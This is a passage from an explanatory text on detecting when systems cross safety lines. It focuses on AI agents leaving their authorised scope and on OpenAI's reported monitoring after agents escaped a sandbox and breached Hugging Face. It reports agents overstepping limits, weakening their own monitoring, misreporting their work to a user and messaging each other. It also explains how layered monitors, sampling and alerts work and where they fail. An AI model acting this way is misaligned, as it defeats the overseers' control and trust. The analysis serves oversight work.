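A hospital with such a model should therefore use both signals in its criterion. A sudden change in the data can trigger an immediate check of the inputs, and little effort is wasted if the alarm is false. The delayed outcomes then show whether accuracy has fallen, and how many earlier drops the faster signal did not detect.

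## AI agents: detecting an action outside the authorised scope

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task by running commands, editing files, sending messages or making purchases. It takes these actions itself, unlike a hospital's model, which only advises a doctor. Its safety boundary is the edge of its authorised scope, the set of actions its operator has permitted for the task.

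The operator sets this boundary rather than finding it by experiment, as engineers do with a pressure vessel, so parts of it are easy to observe. Other parts are harder because scope depends on purpose. If someone asks an agent to clear out old test data, deleting a file may be within scope, while deleting an identical file that belongs to another team is not. Scope is also narrower than access. An agent with a password to a shared server can read everything on it, though its operator may have wanted it to read only one folder.

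### Exact lines and lines that need judgement

| Line | What an observer needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| Contact only the addresses on this list | The list, and a record of every outgoing connection |
| Get approval before writing to the live database | A record of every write and every approval |
| Use only the credentials issued for this task | A record of every login |
| Do only what the request calls for | The request, everything the agent did, and somebody's reading of both |
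| Leave other people's work alone | A record of who owns what, and a view of what counts as interference |

A program can check addresses, approvals and logins exactly, and it can often block an unauthorised action before it happens. Two observers with a complete record can't reasonably disagree about the results of these checks. But the program can check only the traffic that passes through it, and only against rules that someone thought to write.

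Judging whether an action serves the request requires interpretation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model working on a public benchmark with instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The benchmark's own instructions were to submit results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model did that. Deciding which instruction should have prevailed is fairly easy here, but an observer still has to read both. The same action also crossed an exact line, because the model was working in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that was supposed to block outside access. Operators should look for exact lines close to those that need judgement, because crossing an exact line can trigger an alarm without anyone having to interpret the action.

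Having a person approve every action is impractical because agents take too many. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, cites the company's finding that coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests. At ten seconds per command, approving them all would take 127 hours of work a day, and people who approve commands at that rate will soon stop reading them.

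### Why single actions are not enough

Suppose an agent preparing a report reads a customer list, saves a summary containing the list in a shared folder, and three hours later opens that folder to an outside partner. The agent is allowed to take each action on its own, but together they disclose the customer list. To detect this, a monitor must still take the first action into account when the third one happens.

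OpenAI designed a model to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. After a check blocked its first attempt, it continued through steps that could each look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reviews everything the agent has done so far in the task. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

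To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, without giving a number, and that reviewers judged all the missed ones low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the outcome was mild, but the monitor still missed a serious attempt, and next time the command might run.

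Replays are also an imperfect test. A model behaves somewhat randomly, and OpenAI could not rebuild each environment exactly, so the model may not have tried the same thing again. If a replay produces no alert, the monitor may have missed a crossing, or the model may not have crossed the boundary. Letting the user dismiss an alert is also questionable. The user knows best what the request meant, but is also waiting for the result and, like an airline crew close to landing, may be inclined to continue despite a warning.

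### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The agents had no authorised internet access, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data shared by developers, apparently to look for solutions to the test. The table follows OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, except for the date Hugging Face ended the intrusion, which comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

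| Date in 2026 | Crossing or sign of one | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without authorisation | An internal team at OpenAI, at about this time |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity on the research network | A monitoring tool; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents have gained administrator access to an internal service | Staff investigating an outage, who rebuilt the service |
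| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI raised an alert |
| 9 July | Agents get out of their sandbox | Nobody at OpenAI raised an alert |
| 11 July | Agents breach Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut off their access on 13 July |
| 19 July | Agents gain further access inside OpenAI | OpenAI's monitoring tool |

Hugging Face noticed the breach first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's alert, which concerned activity on its own systems, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access and more than eight days after they first extracted data from Hugging Face. Staff connected the alert with the breach on 20 July.

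"No internet access" was an exact and sensibly placed boundary, but OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on these tests. Those monitors look for behaviour that departs from what the company intends. OpenAI says that the system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An unmonitored test produces no alerts, just like a monitored test in which nothing goes wrong, so the display should show which tests have a working monitor.

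Better monitors would have fixed only part of the problem, because people at OpenAI had already seen boundary crossings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had observed agents leaving messages for each other in late May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know this. On 27 June, the on-call staff correctly traced the alert to a security test but let the test continue. Their mistake is understandable because the agents' task was to attack software, so signs of an attack could look like the test working as planned. A written scope that named the permitted targets would have given the staff something to compare the activity with.

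### How quickly the newer monitors respond

OpenAI described its expanded monitoring on 29 October, and Diario TI and Business Today both report the main results. When OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The company also reported a real case from September, in which a model reached the internet during a training run that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

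These are OpenAI's own figures, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. The length of the warning also depends on when the replay's clock starts. The agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face. If the clock had started then, OpenAI could have claimed more than three days' warning. It presumably started with the escape from the sandbox on 9 July, so the 30-minute figure doesn't show how quickly the monitors would have reported the earlier crossing.

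The replay also calls for caution because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor's detection of the same kinds of behaviour. The replay was therefore partly a test on material the designers had already studied. The September case is better evidence in this respect because it was new and real. But it is only one case, and OpenAI knows about it because the monitors caught it, so it can't show how many others they missed. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's October account gives no detection rates.

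The system runs a quick check on everything and then examines suspicious activity more closely. According to Diario TI, small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal values. A second model then reads the agent's recent actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. If the second model flags a problem, an investigating agent examines the full history. For sensitive work, another step compares that history with network records before anyone is called.

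A crossing that the first classifiers miss would normally go no further. OpenAI therefore also passes on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. If it samples each stretch of activity independently, the chance that at least one of $n$ suspicious stretches goes on to the second model is

$$1-0.95^n,$$

which is about even for 14 stretches and 90% for 45. Long tasks give the random check more chances, but a single brief crossing will probably escape it. The sample is more useful for estimating how much the classifiers miss, provided the later layers recognise a crossing when they get one.

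The chain of thought may also become less informative. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use this reasoning, compared with earlier models. OpenAI doesn't penalise a model in training for reasoning that triggers the monitors, because earlier work suggested that such penalties can teach a model to hide bad behaviour without giving it up. The monitors run alongside the agent and don't hold up its actions while they check its reasoning.

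A monitor can detect crossings only in the traffic it reviews. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to Diario TI, they found that about 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If that share did go unreviewed and crossings were spread evenly across the traffic, even a perfect monitor would have missed about one in ten.

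### From the crossing to the stop

An early alert helps only if somebody stops the agent. In its August report, OpenAI says it expects people who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is therefore the default if they are still unsure after that time.

The rule needs a definition of "false". On 27 June, the staff knew that a test started by OpenAI had caused the alert, and they could have called the alert false because they could explain it. An alert about scope should count as false only if the agent was authorised to do what the alert reported, or did not do it.

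The 30 minutes are also only part of the delay. In the worst case, the crossing comes just after a check, so the monitor can't notice it until the next one. The longest delay from the crossing to the stop is

$$D_{\max}=T_{\text{check}}+T_{\text{alert}}+T_{\text{decide}}+T_{\text{stop}}.$$

Suppose a monitor checks every 10 minutes and takes 5 minutes to analyse the activity and send an alert. If the decision then takes 30 minutes and the agent takes 5 minutes to shut down, the total is 50 minutes. The figures other than the 30 minutes are invented, but they are consistent with Diario TI's report that OpenAI's top-priority alerts usually arrive within 15 minutes. The next step is to compare the total with the time to harm.

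| Crossing and harm | Time between them | Would a stop after 50 minutes prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave the sandbox, then breach Hugging Face | More than 30 hours | Yes |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face, then run commands on its servers | About 11.5 hours | It would prevent the commands but not the loss of data |
| The long-running model posts its results publicly | None | No |

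A faster monitor would have made little difference in the July breach, because there were many hours in which to respond. A working monitor and someone willing to act on its alert would have been enough. No checking interval would have been short enough to contain the public post. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it and used the method. Payments and deletions can be equally hard to undo. Operators need to require approval for such actions or block them, because a monitor that reports them afterwards can only help limit the damage.

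The criterion can sometimes apply earlier, when an agent first tries to get past a restriction. The model spent about an hour looking for a way around the sandbox's restrictions before it posted its results. If its first attempt had triggered the alert, the 50-minute process would have finished about ten minutes before the model posted. A refused attempt makes a good caution line because it is exact and nothing has leaked yet. Agents also run into restrictions innocently, for example when they try to download a missing program, so one refusal should probably trigger a log entry and repeated refusals an alert.

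The calculation assumes somebody is available to decide. According to Diario TI, OpenAI gets too many false alarms to run round-the-clock alerts on all its work, so only alerts on frontier training can wake someone at any hour. Alerts on most other work are limited to office hours. An alert at 18:00 on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 09:00 on Monday, about twice the warning time in the July replay. CyberScoop reported in August that unresolved problems would pause the work automatically. By late October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI was still working on a safeguard that would pause work when nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

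Automatic pauses will probably become more important as agents get faster. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. Checks must also be timed by a clock that the agent can't influence, because a check that waits for the agent to do something first could be delayed indefinitely.

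### Most flagged work is authorised

Snowflake, which sells data storage and software for using it, tested its own detector on internal data and published a count of what the detector flagged. The detector examines whole sessions of agent activity. Reviewers looked at 610 flagged sessions in detail.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible | 2 | 0.3% |
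| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every unresolved session turned out to be a real problem, only 8% of the flags would have been right. This is again the effect of low base rates, but another difficulty is particular to agents: the authorised sessions included security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, which involve many of the same actions as an attack. Snowflake found that neither an agent's technique nor the detector's confidence was a good substitute for context.

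An authorised security review and an unauthorised intrusion can produce the same list of commands, and even a more capable model can't tell them apart from that list alone. They differ in what was requested and who approved it, so the monitor needs those records too. Snowflake drew a similar conclusion and plans to show the reviewer ownership, authorisation, requested scope and effect before an alert is escalated.

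The count also gives a rough idea of how disruptive a halt rule would be. If reviewers had to stop every session they couldn't clear, they would have stopped 49 of the 610, at least 21 of them rightly. That seems tolerable. But Snowflake does not describe a 30-minute limit on its reviews, and reviewers working under one would probably have left more of the 561 authorised sessions unresolved. At 30 minutes each, the 610 reviews would take 305 hours, or about 14.5 hours for every confirmed case. A company can reduce the review time by recording authorisations in a form that reviewers can look up in seconds.

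These figures come from a vendor describing its own product, and Snowflake says they don't measure accuracy in normal use. The count covers only sessions the detector selected, so it can't show how many crossings the detector missed. The detector mainly targets people who misuse agents, although the confirmed cases also include agents that went beyond their request. Some of the confirmed actions were attempts that other controls had blocked. Snowflake's design handles one common weakness well, because a session appears as a failure, not as harmless, if the detector crashes or returns garbled output.

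### What the official definition lets people observe

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The agencies' document therefore defines an "SI control incident".

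National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines such an incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The definition covers only those the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

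The October definition covers a loss of control whether or not it causes harm. In slides from May, NIST had proposed a category of "AI-induced incidents" based on harm from the use or failure of AI. Loss of control usually comes before harm, so the October definition leaves more time to respond. Some of its terms are much easier to observe than others.

| Part of the definition | Can someone establish it while the agent is running? |
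|---|---|
| An agent took the action | Yes, if each agent has its own credentials, separate from the user's |
| The action was significant | Only if the operator has listed in advance what counts |
| Nobody instructed it | Often not, because this requires ruling out an attacker |
| It compromised an explicit control | Usually, if a program can check the control |
| It compromised an implicit policy | Not reliably, because nobody has written the policy down |

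The term "uninstructed" causes the most trouble. An agent that sends a confidential file to an outside address may have acted unprompted, or it may have followed an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page (prompt injection). The network record could be identical in both cases, yet only the first is a control incident. The BeyondTrust article that Lebanon24 summarises objects that investigators often don't know what caused an agent's action when it happens. They have the agent's identity, its permissions and a log of what it did. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by the co-founder of another security company, Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot.

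Both critics sell products for this problem, but their point about timing is sound. The distinction is useful afterwards, when a developer needs to know whether to retrain the model or protect it better from attackers. The rule for stopping the agent should not depend on it, since the file has left either way. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident. Applying this definition also requires judgement, though an operator can make part of it exact by counting refused attempts.

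The document's recommended practices are closer to a usable criterion than its definition. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should define each agent's security boundaries and permitted actions, restrict its network access to a strict list, and consider placing canaries in its environment. A canary is a decoy, such as a file or password that no authorised task requires. If an agent uses it, the operator has strong evidence of a crossing without having to work out the agent's intent. False alarms should be rare because authorised work should almost never touch a decoy, but a canary won't detect an agent that strays elsewhere.

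An operator could turn all this into a two-part rule that avoids the words "uninstructed" and "significant". The agent stops at once, without a human decision, if it contacts an unlisted address, uses a credential issued to someone else or touches a decoy. For any other flagged action, a reviewer has 30 minutes to find the authorisation, and the agent stops if the reviewer finds none.

### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

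An agent with access to computer systems may be able to alter its own monitor. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that OpenAI disclosed two cases from October 2026 in which agents weakened the monitoring of their own work. The monitor therefore has to be more independent of the agent than two airspeed probes on the same aircraft are of each other. It needs its own permissions, which the agent can neither use nor change.

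Somebody has to check an agent's account of what it did, and in one of the October cases the agent gave the user a false one. The Mitiga co-founder recommends relying on logs that the receiving system creates, such as a bank's record of a payment, and storing them where the agent can't reach them. The agent's chain of thought is less independent because the agent writes it, but it can warn of a crossing before any network record shows it, so it makes sense to use both.

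Operators also need an independent way to notice when the monitor stops reporting. The agencies recommend that operators decide in advance when to shut agents down after a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. The monitor can send regular "still working" messages, as some sensors do, and a separate system can pause the agent when the messages stop. This interrupts some harmless work whenever the monitor crashes, but that is usually worth it for an agent that can reach outside systems.

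According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies want operators to confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before agents restart. It would also be sensible to log in with the agent's permissions and check that they don't allow changes to the monitor, its alerts or its records.

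## The ambiguity that remains, and how to decide under it

Even with a well-placed line, working instruments and a written rule, operators sometimes can't tell whether they have crossed the line. Two instruments may disagree. Harm may build up slowly, without an event that looks like a crossing. The line may be a capability of an AI model, which its developer tests only occasionally. Or a structure may fail without a warning its instruments can detect. Stopping when in doubt is usually the right default, but operators still need to know how to read two gauges that disagree, and stopping isn't an option for a dam, so each of these cases needs its own rule.

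### Two gauges on one well

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was getting ready to leave BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Workers had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas out. The crew had to find out whether the cement held before replacing much of the heavy drilling mud above it with seawater, which presses down less. They concluded that it did, but that night oil and gas rose up the well and exploded, killing 11 people.

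Drillers call this check a negative pressure test. They lower the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock and watch for signs of a leak. If the cement leaks, pressure builds up in a closed pipe or fluid flows out of an open one, and if it holds, neither happens. According to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the national commission on the disaster, no other test could check the cement at the bottom.

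The crew could read the pressure through the drill pipe and through the "kill line", a 3-inch pipe between the rig and the safety valves on the seabed. With both pipes open to the well, the two gauges should show the same pressure. The table gives their readings in pounds per square inch (psi).

| Time | What the crew did | Drill pipe | Kill line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:55 | Opened both pipes to the well | Jumped from 1,250 to 1,400 | Fell from 1,250 to 645 |
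| 16:58 | Released pressure from the drill pipe, then closed it | Fell only to 260, then rose to 1,262 | Not part of this step |
| 17:26 | Did the same again, after tightening a leaking seal | Fell to 0, then rose to 773 | Not part of this step |
| 17:53 | Released pressure through the kill line, then closed it | Fell to about 0, then rose to 1,400 | Kept flowing until closed |
| From 18:40 | Released pressure from the kill line and watched it for 30 minutes | Stayed at 1,400 | 0, with no flow |

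The crew counted the last step as a pass. According to BP's witnesses, whose accounts Transocean disputes, a supervisor from Transocean, the company that supplied the drilling crew, blamed the 1,400 psi on a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the seal pressed on it and passed pressure down into the well. BP's two site leaders accepted the explanation. One of them had a justified doubt but no rule requiring him to act on it. He later told BP's interviewers that he had gone on about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny.

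None of the experts the investigators consulted thought the bladder effect was real. Even if it were, the pressure would have gone away when the crew released it.

The investigators were right to call the readings "not ambiguous", because only a leaking well could explain both. A sealed well can't keep pushing the drill pipe pressure back up to 1,400 psi, but a leaking well can show 0 psi on the kill line if something is blocking the line. The crew had pumped down an unusually thick fluid that may have clogged it, and somebody may also have left a valve closed.

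Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the cement leaks in 10% of such wells. In a leaking well, the drill pipe shows pressure 99% of the time, and the kill line wrongly shows none 5% of the time. In a sound well, the drill pipe wrongly shows pressure 0.1% of the time, and the kill line correctly shows none 99% of the time. If the gauges fail independently, the chance of a leak when the drill pipe shows pressure and the kill line doesn't is

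$$\frac{0.1\times0.99\times0.05}{0.1\times0.99\times0.05+0.9\times0.001\times0.99}\approx 0.85.$$

The two gauges don't cancel out. Their disagreement raises the chance of a leak from 10% to 85%.

### Voting, and pass criteria that cover disagreement

Engineers often settle disagreements between sensors by two-out-of-three voting. At Macondo, the result would have depended on which three indicators were used. Drill-pipe pressure, kill-line pressure and kill-line flow give a two-to-one vote for a sound well, because a single blockage makes both kill-line readings misleading. Replacing kill-line flow with the volume of water that came back at 17:26 gives a two-to-one vote for a leak, because about 15 barrels came back when a calculation would have predicted three to five.

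When one fault can produce two of the three votes, it's safer to fail the test on any single bad reading that nobody can explain. This leads to more repeated tests. At Macondo, the crew would have had to flush out the thick fluid and start again, but that delay would have been minor compared with a blowout.

BP and Transocean had almost no written criteria for the test. In its final procedure, the drilling-fluid contractor only told the crew to carry out the test. Nobody had calculated what pressures or volumes to expect, and one site leader admitted they had never discussed what to do if the test failed. According to the *Chief Counsel's Report*, a procedure should give the expected pressures and volumes, state what counts as a pass or a fail, and explain how to deal with odd readings.

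A badly written criterion could have done as much harm as none. BP's permit said that the test would take place on the kill line, which is partly why the crew ran the last step there. A rule that required "no flow from the kill line for 30 minutes" would have passed this well. The rule has to cover every relevant reading and say what happens when they disagree. For example:

"The test passes only if both pipes stay at zero for 30 minutes after the crew has released the pressure. If either rises above 50 psi, the test has failed. The crew must then clear both pipes, repeat the test and call the engineers on shore before doing anything else."

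The 50 psi is invented, but any sensible figure would have failed the well before 17:30.

The rule should also set a standard for explanations, since tired, experienced people can nearly always think of one. An explanation should count only after it has passed a check that could have refuted it. Releasing the pressure was such a check, and the result had already contradicted the bladder theory by the time someone proposed it.

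Outside reviewers can help only if someone asks them. About an hour after the test, a BP engineer in Houston, who had the rig's pressure data on his screen, phoned the rig. The site leader told him that the test had run into problems but that they had been resolved. The investigators found no sign that anyone on shore discussed the test further.

### Harm that accumulates without an event

At Macondo, the cement either leaked or didn't, so there was a fact to discover. Some harms are more gradual. If a popular chatbot makes mental illness slightly worse every week for a small share of its users, the harm doesn't begin on any particular day, and no single conversation explains it.

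*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines how rules for reporting AI incidents work in cases like this. It introduces eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor asks whether AI helped cause the incident, whether the incident is in scope, and whether it is on a short list of incidents that always need immediate escalation, such as theft of a model's weights (the numbers that define the model). The other criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

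They then applied the criteria to ten incidents. They escalated five, including a state-sponsored hacking campaign and large numbers of sexualised deepfakes. Two led to an alert, which calls for sharing information or offering help. One of these involved a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work. They discarded the other three: military targeting systems, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, and a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

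The ricin case is worrying because the assessors discarded it when nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved, so unresolved doubt led to no response. That default is hard to defend when a case may involve a weapon of mass destruction and an alert would take little effort.

The results are weak evidence that the criteria work. Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework on incidents they had chosen, and they acknowledge that other assessors might make different judgement calls. They do not report having a second team sort the same incidents independently. Two of the five escalations, deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, are also hard to follow. An incident normally has to reach level 4 on a five-level severity scale to be escalated. They report that both did so once the assessors treated many small cases as one, but also that neither reached level 4 in any category when measured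 against the scale's own descriptions. The assessors seem to have escalated both because they thought the harm was obviously severe. They may well be right, but a different team could not reproduce the decision from the written rule.

### Four ways to miss an incident

The paper is more convincing about why existing rules miss things. Gomez and colleagues draw on the exercise and their reading of the law as of April 2026 to identify four design patterns that lead to under-detection.

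Some criteria require proof of harm, even though the danger comes earlier. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon, or find that a thief has copied its weights, but it can't see what happens next. If it must report only when someone gets hurt, it has no duty to report a danger that nobody else knows about. The World Health Organization avoids this problem for diseases such as smallpox by requiring governments to report even a single case.

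Rules also tend to be applied to each incident separately. At the peak of the Grok deepfake incident, users were generating about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour with the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity and all the images together 4 or 5, so an assessor who scores one image at a time would miss the higher severity.

Engineers can't directly monitor some thresholds that lawyers find clear. For example, the EU's AI Act covers infringements of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights". To turn this into a trigger, a developer would have to list all those obligations, work out what would infringe each one, and find signs of those infringements in its own data.

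The last pattern is to look for events when the harm continues all the time at a low level across a large population. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harm crosses borders every day, so a rule that counts it as a trigger would always be active, and excluding it would mean never responding to it.

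The table compares the AI Act with California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, and with DORA, the EU's rules on the digital resilience of financial firms. It follows the paper's account of all three.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of thresholds | Serious harm to a person's health; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage | Over 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected; over 24 hours; two or more EU countries; over €100,000 lost |
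| Does harm have to come first? | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | Usually, but not if a model deceives its developer to get around controls | Yes, though disruption to a service is enough |
| Do related incidents count together? | The Act mentions harm spreading at scale but has no working rule | No | Yes, if they share a root cause |

SB 53 has the clearest numerical thresholds, but they are very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall below both thresholds. DORA's lower figures suit a bank, whose staff can count clients and hours of disruption. Nobody has an equally good way to count psychological harm, so copying DORA's numbers into an AI law would not be enough.

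The paper infers from the wording of the AI Act and SB 53 that these laws would miss incidents. It applied the new criteria to its ten test cases but did not apply either law to them, so it doesn't measure how many incidents each law would miss.

### Triggering on a change in the rate

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose triggering on an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of the harm. Banks already do this with fraud, expecting some losses every month and escalating when they exceed a set tolerance.

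Suppose a company checks a random million users a week, and 0.07% normally show the warning signs. It expects 700 cases, and chance alone moves the count by about $\sqrt{700}\approx26$. If it set the alarm three times that far above the average, at about 780 cases, it would detect a rise of 11% and get a false alarm about once in 14 years. If it checked only 10,000 users, it would expect 7 cases and need 15 to raise the alarm, so the rate could double unnoticed. The method therefore needs a lot of data, most of which belongs to the companies the rule is meant to constrain.

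It also requires everyone to count the same thing. OpenAI reports risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic has reported "disempowerment potential", which was severe in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the Claude interactions it studied. These categories overlap but don't match, so nobody can add or compare the figures. Gomez and colleagues want developers and regulators to agree on categories, then monitor continuously, and only then set tolerances.

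A more basic weakness is that the proposal treats today's rate as normal. If 500,000 people a week are at risk and the number stays there, the alarm never sounds. The alarm can also miss a slow rise, the kind of drift Rasmussen described. If the company resets its baseline every quarter and the rate grows by 5% each time, every quarter stays well below the 11% increase needed for an alarm, yet after three years the rate is 80% higher.

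It would help to keep the baseline fixed until someone outside the company agrees to change it, and to set a ceiling that triggers a response however slowly the rate reaches it. The Bank of England's operational resilience rules similarly require firms to define the point at which disruption becomes intolerable. Choosing a ceiling for psychological harm would be unpleasant because the company or regulator would have to state publicly how many people it is prepared to see harmed, but without one it accepts however many are harmed.

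### When the line is a capability

A developer can also cross a line without doing anything harmful, by training a model that is able to do harm. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses the word "tripwire" for a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk and should therefore trigger strong safeguards. The company commits in advance that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if they aren't. His six examples include the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a biological or chemical weapon, and the ability to greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws.

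He sets a high bar for tripwires. The threat must be plausible, and it must have at least a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The safeguards must also be hard to put in place, since a company can adopt easy ones straight away.

People who call for AI "red lines", which no developer may cross, usually want the lines to be clear and measurable. Company policies have often fallen short. In late 2024, OpenAI's framework referred to a model that gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone making a weapon, and two evaluators with identical test results could disagree about whether the improvement was meaningful. Karnofsky thought such wording worked only while models did badly on easy tests, because a model that fails an easy test is far from the line under almost any interpretation of the wording.

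His solution is the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons, the test might be whether the model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes may still be unable to cause a disaster in the real world, but there is no harder test left that could show this. He suggests that people should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly.

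In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level for cyber capability in its framework. On 1 September it said the model had reached that level. For up to a month, then, the company had a model that might have crossed its most serious line, and anyone writing a rule for that situation had to decide whether "cannot rule out" counts as a crossing.

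The main argument for counting it is that failed tests say little about what a model can't do. If a model fails all of $n$ independent attempts, the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker who can try 50 times has an over 99% chance of succeeding at least once. So a model can fail every test its developer runs and still be very useful to someone willing to keep trying. Better tools or instructions could also raise the success rate above what the developer saw.

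Another reason is that developers test at intervals and safeguards take time to build. Suppose a model's success rate on dangerous tasks doubles every four months as training continues, the company tests every three months, and it needs two months to install its safeguards. In the worst case, the rate grows by a factor of $2^{5/4}\approx2.4$ between a test and the safeguards being ready, so the company would have to start work when the measured rate is about 42% of the dangerous level. Waiting for proof that the model is over the line would use up more than this margin. In Astra's case, OpenAI was first unsure and then confirmed a crossing, but it made both judgements itself, and one case doesn't show how often this will happen.

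The argument against this rule is that no finite number of tests can completely rule out a capability. Applied literally, the rule will put every reasonably strong model over the line permanently, and staff will learn to ignore the alarm. The safeguards can also delay or restrict useful applications, which Karnofsky warns could have serious downsides. The rule may also put honest companies at a disadvantage, because a company that tests thoroughly and admits its doubts has to restrict its model, while a competitor that runs a few easy tests and reports no concerns does not.

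These objections are serious if the rule leaves "rule out" undefined, but much weaker if the company defines it beforehand. For example, it could count the capability as ruled out when tests show with 95% confidence that the model succeeds at named tasks less than 1% of the time, which takes about 300 failed attempts in a row. If the company hasn't shown this by a fixed date, the model counts as over the line, so the company gains nothing by skipping the tests. The company could still choose tasks that make the standard easier to meet, so someone outside it should approve the list.

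The 1% figure is itself a choice. At that rate, an attacker with 50 attempts would still have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, so the right figure depends on how many attempts attackers can make and how often defenders would catch them.

With a definition like this, a company that cannot rule out a crossing should treat the line as crossed, but it can still grade its response. While the doubt lasts, it can restrict access to the model and tighten security, and reverse both if later tests are reassuring. It can keep the most expensive measures for a confirmed crossing, as long as it could put them in place before the model does any damage.

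### When the instruments show nothing

Mines store the wet waste from processing ore, called tailings, behind dams. At about 12:28 on 25 January 2019, a tailings dam collapsed at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil. Its slope gave way in less than 10 seconds, and 9.7 million cubic metres of tailings, about three-quarters of what the dam held, flowed out within five minutes. The collapse killed more than 200 people.

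The mining company Vale monitored the dam with ground-based radar, survey markers, devices that detect internal movement and dozens of gauges for internal water levels. A recorder read some of the gauges every five minutes. *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* (Robertson, de Melo and colleagues, 2019) concluded that none of these devices had detected a precursor. A high-quality drone video taken a week before the failure also showed no sign of distress.

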